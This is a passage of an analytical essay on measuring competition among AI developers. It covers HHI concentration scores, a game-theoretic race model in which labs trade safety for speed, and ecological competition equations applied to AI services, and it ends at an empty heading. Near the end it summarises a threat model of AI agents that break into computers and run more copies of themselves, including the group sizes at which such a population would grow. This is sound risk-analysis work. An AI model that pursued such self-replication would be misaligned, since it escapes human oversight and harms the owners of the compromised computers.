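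The shares depend on what the analyst counts as the market. Suppose these four firms sell AI models for programming, and the analyst decides that programmers could just as well use general-purpose models from ten other firms. This doubles the size of the market, so the original firms' shares halve to 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and each of the ten others has 5 per cent. The four firms contribute 750 points and the ten contribute 250, for a total of 1,000, which is two-thirds lower than before even though no customer has switched firms.

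Economists usually set a market's boundary by asking what buyers would switch to. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when new models arrived on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic's new Sonnet models took users mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on the use of other companies' models. This suggests that the relevant market is narrower than AI models as a whole. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculates a separate HHI for each type of use on OpenRouter in 2025 and finds that a small number of commercial providers dominate some types, including translation, programming, and legal and health tasks.

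These choices would remain even with complete data. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) measured how concentrated the ownership of a cryptocurrency token was, when every transaction in it was public. The HHI ranged from 109 to 2,336, depending on choices such as which holders they counted and whether they treated several addresses as one owner. They considered all of these choices defensible and recommended reporting a range instead of a single score.

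### Three scores for AI models

Published concentration scores for AI models differ by a factor of four. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a score of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026 in the market for inference services, meaning the sale of answers from trained models. Market shares are assigned to the companies that developed the models. OpenAI has 34 per cent, DeepSeek has 13 per cent, and the four largest companies together have 81 per cent. The datasets Du describes contain prices, training costs and model characteristics but no sales records, so it is unclear whether the shares refer to revenue, customers or volume.

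Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets a score of 1,149 from companies' shares of usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. The largest company had 19 per cent and no other reached 16. In Du's market, OpenAI's 34 per cent share alone contributes 34² = 1,156 points, more than Akimitsu's score for the entire market. The leading firm's apparent size therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two scores. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to choose between models, and its records do not cover people who use ChatGPT or businesses that buy directly from OpenAI. Akimitsu's score is also a lower bound, because it leaves out the squared shares of the small companies that OpenRouter groups together.

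The lowest score, about 490, is based on each developer's share of frontier model releases. Akimitsu takes it from Epoch AI's records for 2025, which list 164 such models. A model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with a hundred million users, so the score is a reasonable measure of how many organisations can build advanced models but a poor measure of how customers are distributed among them.

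Concentration is much higher when the same 164 models are grouped by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of them (48 per cent) and American organisations 68 (41 per cent), and those two shares alone give an HHI of more than 4,000. This is equivalent to fewer than three equal-sized rivals, compared with about twenty when the models are grouped by company. The country figure is more useful to someone worried about an arms race, and the company figure to someone worried about commercial pressure.

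### The line between moderate and high

Du calls a market with a score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated". That was correct under the 2010 US guidelines, which used the term for scores between 1,500 and 2,500, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. But under the 2023 guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Du published in March 2026, after the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, told staff in February 2025 that the agency would keep the 2023 version. The FTC enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice.

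The agencies first used the 1,800 threshold in 1982, dropped it in 2010 and brought it back in 2023, so a market that stayed at 2,086 throughout would have gone from highly to moderately concentrated and back again. The Department of Justice says the agencies returned to the original thresholds because these better reflect the law and the risks to competition. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a wider shift in the guidelines' emphasis from firms' market power to market structure, and notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts. The agencies set the threshold partly as a matter of legal policy, and not by observing the score at which competition fails.

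The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. A high HHI without a merger does not trigger this presumption. A merger between firms with shares of a and b per cent raises the index by 2ab. If two firms with 8 per cent each merged in Du's market, the HHI would rise by 128 points and the presumption would apply, though the firms could try to rebut it.

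### Concentration further up the supply chain

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises as one moves from AI models back to the materials and machines they depend on. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and chip-design software 2,030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, scores 4,174, and three companies share the whole market. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, and 90² is 8,100. Lithography machines for the most advanced chips score the maximum of 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

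These scores describe dependence better than they describe rivalry. Akimitsu argues that for inputs such as gallium, a metal used in chips, the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it, since gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1 per cent of the cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.1 per cent, but a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. A dozen AI companies can compete fiercely while all depending on the same packaging plant. An analyst who reported only the score for models would miss that dependence, and the score for lithography alone might lead them to conclude that there is no competition in AI.

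### What OpenRouter's own records changed

Many studies of the AI market rely on the figures OpenRouter publishes on its website. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) obtained a licence to use its internal records for *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. These records cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 and, unlike the public figures, show what customers paid. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the tokens that language models process worldwide.

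Concentration among model developers fell by 26 per cent over 27 months when measured by tokens, from an HHI of 1,509 to 1,117, but rose by 72 per cent when measured by spending, from 1,996 to 3,436. Both measures cover the same customers on the same platform, and they differ because some companies sell far more expensive tokens than others. In the last week of the data, open-weight models accounted for 48 per cent of tokens but only 15 per cent of spending, so a closed model's token cost about five times as much on average.

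| Source and what it counts | Date | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du: inference services | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu: usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu: frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Borri and colleagues: tokens on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 1,117 | 9.0 |
| Borri and colleagues: spending on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 3,436 | 2.9 |

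The licensed data changed other findings that Demirer and colleagues had drawn from the public figures. They had reported that the average price per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, but they could see only list prices. The price customers paid fell by about 30 per cent. They had also described rapid turnover among the leading companies, whereas the spending figures show the market consolidating. Borri and colleagues attribute the 48 per cent share for open-weight models to Demirer and colleagues' paper, but its December 2025 version puts the share consistently below 30 per cent. This discrepancy does not affect the gap between use and spending, which appears in Borri and colleagues' own records.

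Spending is probably the better basis for judging who can pay for the next generation of models. Tokens may be better for judging whose models would cause the most disruption if they failed. Outsiders can calculate only the token-based measure from public data, and only for a platform that handles 2% of the world's use.

### Concentration is not competition

Even a well-measured HHI only describes how firms share a market, and economists have long warned against treating that as a measure of how hard they compete. Akimitsu summarises three such warnings, all from 2019. Shapiro argues that broad concentration figures often don't correspond to a real market, and that even in a properly defined market, concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. Syverson stresses that conclusions about market power depend on how one defines and measures it. Berry and colleagues object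 to inferring market power directly from concentration, and want analysts to study each industry separately.

Du's data include an example of a price war in a highly concentrated market. The HHI for inference services was 3,215 in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,650 in the third, which is highly concentrated under either set of guidelines. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du finds a statistical break in token prices that month and attributes it to competition. Judged by the HHI alone, the market would appear less competitive in 2024 than in 2026.

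Akimitsu replies that concentration is informative when the analyst draws the market boundary where substitution becomes hard. This works well for lithography, where a chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has no other supplier, and the HHI of 10,000 reflects that. It works less well for models, because OpenRouter's data cover only one company's customers, and nobody chose that boundary by testing what buyers would switch to. The reply also addresses only the part of the objection about boundaries. The HHI still rises by the same amount whether a company gains share by building better models or by shutting out rivals.

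An alternative to measuring concentration is to look at how easily customers switch. If they switch easily, even a company with a large share has to compete to keep it. In the last 90 days of Borri and colleagues' data, on average only 35 per cent of the ten most-used models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85 per cent of the top ten developers. Customers seem to replace models quickly but stay within the same small group of companies, so counting new leading models would overstate how competitive the market is.

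Using several suppliers is another sign of competition, because a customer who already has a second supplier can leave the first more easily. The average OpenRouter account has used more than five models, and 70 per cent of users have used at least two providers. In a single month, however, only 36 per cent of applications on the platform used two or more models, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on Azure. The share of firms using several models in a given month doubled to about 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but for most of those firms one model still accounted for more than 90 per cent of use. The researchers think these firms were trying models out.

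Analysts can also measure how strongly demand responds to price. If a seller can raise its price and lose few customers, competition on price is weak. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But expensive models tend to be better, so customers may be paying for quality rather than ignoring price. Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with about 11 per cent more use. When Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with the licensed data, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. This market currently has no reliable estimate of price response, even though daily prices are public.

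The Boone indicator, named after the economist Jan Boone, measures how severely a market punishes inefficient firms. In its simplest form, an analyst fits the equation

ln(profit) = α + β × ln(marginal cost)

across firms, where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The stronger the competition, the more negative β should be. If β is −2, a firm whose costs are 10 per cent above a rival's earns about 17 per cent less profit. If β is −6, it earns about 44 per cent less. This comes closer to what people mean by competition than an HHI does, and it correctly allows for efficient firms driving out weak ones. But AI companies rarely publish what a token costs them to produce, and the formula cannot handle a company that makes a loss, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

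Ecologists also estimate competition coefficients, which measure how much each rival slows another's growth. The market measures above all concern competition for customers, but the competition that worries AI safety researchers is often a race to build a capability first, which can be intense even between laboratories that sell nothing.

### A race with safety as the price

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so cutting precautions improves a team's chances of winning. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

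A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity is μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. On the other hand, the team has made its AI riskier by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

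se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so if μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the probability for five teams to 60 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team, so it takes more risk when a rival is close. The table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 0.5.

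| Whose capability a team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The formulas show whether danger rises or falls under the model's assumptions, but they do not forecast it. Relaxing the assumption that teams have no information probably gives the most surprising result. Having information never makes teams safer than having none, but public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low, as the μ = 1 columns show.

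Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is the middle row, where teams know only their own strength and going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. In this case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

Going from two equal teams to five lowers the HHI from 5,000 to 2,000. The danger rises in four of the table's six comparisons, stays at zero in one and falls in one. At an HHI of 2,000, the probability of disaster ranges from 0 to 72 per cent, depending on what the teams know and how much skill matters. Better sales data would make the HHI more precise but would not narrow that range, because the calculation does not include enmity, information or the importance of skill.

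Real market shares are an even less reliable guide to competitiveness than these equal teams suggest. A laboratory that has not released a product has no market share but may still be close to winning the race. Many of the companies that make OpenRouter's market look fragmented sell cheap models and may not be in the race at all. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies cut more corners, or have more accidents, when the HHI is lower.

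### Observable signs of a race

Some of the race model's variables have rough counterparts that outsiders can observe. The lead Δ could be a capability gap in months, the time since the leader released a model as good as its rival's current best. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on an intelligence index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 60 to 61. Measuring the gap in months instead of benchmark points avoids this problem, because it only requires knowing which model is better.

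GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year. From about April 2024 until the data end in December 2025, the lead changed hands more often and usually by smaller steps. In the race model, shorter leads mean less safety when capabilities are public. Public rankings help make capabilities public, so publishing a good measure of the race could change how the teams compete. Releases are also only partial evidence of capabilities, because a laboratory may have a much stronger unreleased model.

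A gap of two months is hard to interpret without knowing how much time a company could save by dropping its precautions. In the model, going from complete safety to none raises a team's score by 1, so one unit of capability equals the lead a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If those precautions take three months, a leader that is one month ahead has Δ = 1/3, and with enmity of 1 it chooses a safety level of only 1/3. A leader that is three months ahead could take every precaution and still win. It is therefore worth recording how long precautions take alongside the capability gap.

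The best-known evidence on testing time is an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. Citing people familiar with the process, it said that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Testing time is a weak indicator of a company's precautions unless the company also publishes which tests it ran, because automation can shorten testing without any tests being skipped.

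Enmity is the hardest variable to observe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce it by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. An analyst could count such agreements, but it would be harder to establish how bad a company's leaders think a rival's victory would be.

The most direct sign of competitive pressure on safety may be a clause in a company's own safety policy. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is close to the race model's assumption that each team sets its safety level in response to the others. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other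 developer's. It also promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, so outsiders could count the adjustments without needing market shares or benchmark scores.

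## Competition between AI systems in population models

In ecology, the competition coefficient measures how much one rival holds back another, which market share does not. It comes from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s. The equations could also describe AI services, provided we can decide what to count. Estimating the coefficient usually requires disturbing the system, which is much harder to do with AI companies than with plants.

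### The Lotka-Volterra equations

For two populations of sizes N₁ and N₂, the equations are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The left-hand side is how fast each population grows or shrinks. The growth rate, r, is how fast a population grows per member when nothing limits it. The carrying capacity, K, is the size at which a population stops growing if it has no rival. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one member of population 2 on the growth of population 1, relative to the effect of one of population 1's own members. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two extra members of population 2 slow population 1's growth as much as one extra member of its own.

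The two populations can coexist at stable sizes if

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

If the capacities are equal, the populations can coexist only when both coefficients are below 1, meaning that each population limits its own growth more than its rival's. If only the condition for α₁₂ holds, population 1 drives out population 2, and vice versa. If neither holds, the winner depends on the populations' starting sizes. The growth rates do not appear in these conditions, so a fast-growing service may still eventually lose.

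### What the symbols would mean for AI

The competition coefficient between two AI services depends on whether their populations are measured in users or tokens. Suppose 100 programmers do all their work with service A. When service B launches, all 100 open an account there and move half their work to it, but keep their accounts with A. A has lost no users, so B's competition coefficient on A is 0 if the population is users. If the population is tokens, and both models need the same number for a given task, A loses one token for every token B serves, so the coefficient is 1.

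An analyst could also define the population as the number of running copies of each model. Suppose both companies rent chips in the same full data centre, and a copy of B needs four chips while a copy of A needs one. Each new copy of B then displaces four copies of A, so the coefficient is 4. An analyst interested in revenue would probably count tokens, while one worried about AI systems that act on their own might count copies. The two would report very different levels of competition between the same services.

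The carrying capacity is just as open to interpretation. If demand sets it, A can grow when B closes, but if A's chips are already fully occupied, A can't grow however many of B's customers want to switch. If the data centre has 400 chips, the capacities are 400 copies of A or 100 of B, and the coefficients are 4 and 0.25. These equal the capacity ratios, so the case lies on the boundary of the coexistence condition. Any mix that fills the building can persist, and the equations cannot predict which company gets the chips.

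The carrying capacity K also changes quickly in AI, although the standard equations treat it as fixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that daily use of OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025.

### Why a snapshot cannot reveal competition

Two populations that each have a capacity of 100 and a competition coefficient of 0.5 settle at 66.7 each, because 66.7 + 0.5 × 66.7 ≈ 100. Two populations with capacities of 66.7 and no effect on each other settle at the same sizes, so an observer who sees only the sizes cannot tell strong competition from none.

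If we remove one population, the other rises to 100 in the first case and stays at 66.7 in the second. The table includes two more pairs that look identical until we remove a population.

| Competition coefficient | Capacity of each | Size of each together | Size of one after removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.25 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |
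| 0.9 | 126.7 | 66.7 | 126.7 |

All four pairs have equal shares, so each has an HHI of 5,000. The coefficient equals the survivor's rise after the removal divided by the size of the population removed, which in the third row is 33.3/66.7, or 0.5. Economists use a closely related quantity, the diversion ratio, which is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a particular rival.

A longer record may not reveal the competition coefficient α. If two populations stay equal as they grow (N₁ = N₂ = N), both equations reduce to dN/dt = rN × (1 − (1 + α)N/K). The value of (1 + α)/K is the same in every row of the table, so all four pairs follow the same curve. Forecasters who fit these equations to the sales of competing technologies can face the same problem. When sales rise together, a fit can match past sales and predict future sales perfectly even if its competition coefficient is completely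 wrong.

### How ecologists do it

In a removal experiment, ecologists take one species out of some plots, keep similar plots as controls, and compare how the other species does in each. In a density experiment, they grow the species at several starting densities, alone and mixed, and find the coefficients that best fit the observed growth. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause took a similar approach in the 1930s, growing two kinds of yeast separately and then together.

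Large communities need many more of these experiments because n species have n(n − 1) coefficients, so ten AI companies would have 90. *Structural stability estimated through critical perturbation determines evolutionary persistence* (Lurgi and Pascual-García, 2025) models 47 plant and 46 animal species and avoids the problem by assuming a single strength of competition between species within each group.

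They also show why a measured coefficient needs careful interpretation. Species in their model compete but also help each other, as plants and pollinators do, and this help lowers the "effective" competition between species. AI companies have mixed relationships too. Google sells its own Gemini models but also hosts Anthropic's Claude on its cloud. If Claude disappeared, Google might gain Gemini customers and lose hosting income, so the sign of the coefficient could depend on which effect the analyst counts.

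### Outages as removal experiments

A service outage can act as a removal experiment because researchers can observe how other AI services respond when one is unavailable, but a few hours may be too short to measure the full effect. In the example with a coefficient of 0.5, suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. One day after the removal, the survivor has grown only from 66.7 to 68.9, and researchers using that change would estimate a coefficient of about 0.03. It takes a month to reach 97.6. An outage can show how many people keep a second service ready, but it probably understates how many would switch permanently.

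Outages also tend to coincide with events that themselves change the use of rival services. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that came just as users were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US military. An analyst comparing ChatGPT's traffic before and during that outage would have had to separate people who returned to ChatGPT because of the outage from people who were leaving it anyway.

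Competing services sometimes fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, notes that the failures may have been unrelated, but that customers switching services and software automatically retrying requests may also have strained the alternatives. If switching was the cause, customers treat these services as substitutes, but the usage records would show use of all of them falling together, which looks like the opposite of competition.

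*An Empirical Characterization* gives researchers a record of outages at eight services from three companies. It finds that ChatGPT's failures are less frequent than Claude's but take longer to resolve, which makes them better candidates for a removal test because customers have more time to react. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment, but it studies how AI affects small investors' trading rather than which AI service they switch to.

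### Bans and paid abstinence

A government ban lasts longer than an outage and is unrelated to how busy the service is. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a national ban on ChatGPT to study what software developers lose without it. Switching to another AI model would have hidden part of that loss, but the paper checks for this and concludes that moves to other general-purpose models did not affect its results. It also looks separately at projects in programming languages supported by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, because the ban should have done less harm there if many developers had moved to Copilot.

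This is weak evidence about competition today, because users had few rivals to switch to. Claude, for example, had not yet launched in Europe. In the equations, we cannot measure population 1's effect on population 2 by removing population 1 if population 2 is barely present.

Researchers can also pay people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users, all willing to give up AI for $40 a week, were randomly assigned to abstain for one day or two weeks. Because participants gave up all AI at once, the experiment could not show which service would gain from another's absence. A similar experiment could show this by paying people to give up only ChatGPT and recording how much they use Claude and Gemini. At the same rate, paying 600 people for two weeks would cost $48,000. This is the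 closest outsiders could come to an ecologist's removal experiment, and random assignment would avoid most of the problems with outages.

### Adding a rival instead of removing one

Model launches are far more common than removals, and they test the same coefficient by adding a competitor instead of removing one. Fradkin tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later extended this to six launches on OpenRouter and two on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For the OpenRouter launches, they plotted use of the new model and its leading rivals for 20 days before and after each launch.

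Anthropic's Sonnet models mainly displace their own predecessors. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew, so the coefficient of newer Sonnet models on older ones would be near 1. Their coefficient on other companies' models would be close to 0. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of OpenRouter within a week, but the other leading models stayed on their previous trends, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that it expanded the market. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply after GPT-4o arrived. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so OpenAI was mostly replacing its own products.

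The near-zero coefficients between companies are less reliable than they look. Total use grew fivefold in three months, so a model could lose customers to a newcomer and still show rising traffic. Grok Code Fast 1 was also free in a popular coding app, so part of its use may have been work that nobody would have paid for. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs strong assumptions: that nothing else disturbed the market at the time of the launch, and that the retirement of the old model did not push customers onto the new one. They would have preferred to assign access to models at random.

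Fradkin offers independent evidence for weak competition between companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even though its input tokens cost more than twice as much. It also did worse on a coding benchmark, scoring 60.4 per cent without extended reasoning to Gemini's 72.9 per cent. Customers who stay with a more expensive and apparently weaker product probably do not see the two as close substitutes, though they may just not have switched yet.

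*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examines competition between AI and older technology by studying what happened when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to people without an account. It compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that used Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but the researchers detected no fall in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. A user count or a share of all "information services" would have shown ChatGPT growing relative to the search engines, even though there was no sign that it was taking searches from them.

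### Price changes

A price change is a milder intervention than a removal. To estimate competition between A and B, an analyst needs to know how use of B responds when A changes its price, but the sellers of the leading models rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in only 0.9 per cent of the weekly observations that Demirer and colleagues collected, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models.

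That is why their price estimate compares hosts of the same open-weight model. The estimate covers only how a host's price affects use of that same host, and Borri and colleagues could not reproduce it with the licensed data. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so some of the apparent sensitivity to price may come from the software rather than from customers. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure competition between data centres more than competition between AI systems.

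### A simulated marketplace

Simulations avoid the shortage of experiments because researchers can add or remove a model whenever they like. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) gave seven real models 500 factual questions and recorded which answers were correct. They then simulated ten users who choose between the models. At each step, five of the users each ask one question. Users mostly pick the models they prefer, occasionally try another, and adjust their preferences based on whether the answer was correct.

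In each of two runs, six models competed for the first 100 steps and a seventh joined for the next 100. In one run, the seventh was Qwen3, the most accurate of them all. In the other, it was DeepSeek V3.2, which had average accuracy and entered a market that Qwen3 already dominated. The table shows each model's percentage share of questions.

| Model | Before Qwen3 | After Qwen3 | Before DeepSeek | After DeepSeek |
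|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | – | 36.0 | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.0 | 11.6 | – | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 12.8 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The first two columns don't give reliable competition coefficients. Qwen3 took 36 points, of which 9.4 came from DeepSeek and none from Kimi, which would imply coefficients of 0.26 on DeepSeek and 0 on Kimi. But in the second run, Qwen3's share rose by 6.2 points after DeepSeek arrived, so the same method would make DeepSeek's effect on it negative, as if a new rival had helped. More likely, the simulated users were still learning that Qwen3 gave the best answers. Comparing each run with one that had no newcomer, the way ecologists use control plots, would separate the effect of competition from that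 of learning.

Only the models' accuracy was measured. Kim and colleagues assumed the number of users, how they choose and how they learn. Their wider framework allows for price and speed, but the users in this experiment care only about correct answers. They also always know when an answer is correct, which is rarely true of people who ask factual questions. The number of questions is fixed at five per step, so a new model can gain use only by taking it from others. If Grok Code Fast 1 did expand the market, this simulation could not have reproduced that.

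### Populations of agents that help each other grow

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, every extra member makes further growth harder. In populations that cooperate, extra members can make it easier. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species this benefit produces a strong Allee effect, in which a population below a threshold size dies out and one above it grows.

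Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. They are unusually clear about what they count. A unit is an active AI system that can help to add further units, so a stolen copy of a model that nobody is running does not count, and a controller with its internal subagents counts as one. Their growth equation is

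τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

Here τ is the average length of an attempt to add units, and p(N) is the probability that N agents working together succeed. A success adds κ new units per existing unit, and the population loses a fraction μ of its units during each attempt, for example because defenders shut them down. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, it grows when the agents succeed in more than one in five attempts.

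Crawley and Tanaka assume that larger groups fail less often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

N₀ is the size of the largest group that a laboratory has tested, p₀ is that group's success rate, and β is the gain from collaboration. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The laboratory would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the model is safe. But the threshold is about 463 agents, and a larger group would grow even though no individual agent had become more capable.

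Of these quantities, only β has any connection to data. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, with the other values unchanged, the threshold varies from 88 to about 1,800 agents. Raising the required success rate from 20 to 25 per cent increases the threshold from 463 to about 2,900. Crawley and Tanaka describe the fits as a consistency check and warn against extrapolating from three points. The test also does not measure whether agents can set up more agents, which is the task in the equation.

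The threshold also depends on the shape of the curve. If communication between agents becomes a bottleneck, there may be no threshold when β is low. If very large groups interfere with each other, there is an upper limit (about 2,600 agents in the paper's example) as well as a lower one.

The equation has no competition coefficient because it includes neither a carrying capacity nor a rival population. Crawley and Tanaka assume that vulnerable computers never become scarce. If they did, κ would have to fall as the population grew, and two groups of agents looking for the same computers would begin to slow each other's growth. Estimating that effect would require testing each group alone and then both together in a closed environment. Only the large laboratories could easily run these tests. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on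 cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

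## Interconnectivity: a stability test and the network of AI suppliers

A competition coefficient describes one pair of rivals. In a larger network, a disturbance can pass from one pair to the next and return to where it began, so stability depends on all the links together. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May found a formula for how much interconnection a system can have before it becomes unstable. The formula uses the number of parts in the system, the share of possible links that exist, and the strength of those links. A new dataset of AI organisations gives rough values for the first two, but not for link strength.

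### May's limit

May tested a belief held by many ecologists of his time, that large, richly connected ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. He used a hypothetical system of S parts at equilibrium. Each entry in a table called the community matrix is an interaction strength, which measures how much a small rise in one part speeds up or slows down another part's growth. May gave a randomly chosen share C of the entries (the connectance) random values with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and set the rest to zero. Each part also damps itself at a rate of 1, so on its own it would return to equilibrium after a disturbance.

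Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate the result. When S is large, the system is almost certain to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain not to if the left-hand side is above 1.

The reason is that each part is pushed by about SC others. Some push it up and some push it down, so the pushes partly cancel, and their combined size, roughly σ√(SC), grows only with the square root of their number. Disturbances die out if this combined push is weaker than the self-damping, but grow if it is stronger, because the neighbours then push each part away faster than it can settle. Mathematically, each eigenvalue of the table gives the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. The eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, and the system becomes unstable when the disc reaches past zero.

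In a system of 100 companies with a connectance of 0.1, each company is affected by about ten others. If σ is 0.30, the formula gives 0.30 × √10 = 0.95 and the system is stable, but raising σ to 0.35 gives 1.11 and makes it unstable. Adding companies can also make the system unstable. With σ at 0.30 and connectance still at 0.1, it reaches the limit at 111 companies. But a system twice as large is just as stable at the same σ if each part keeps the same number of links, because size and connectance affect the result only through their product, SC.

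### How the kind of link changes the limit

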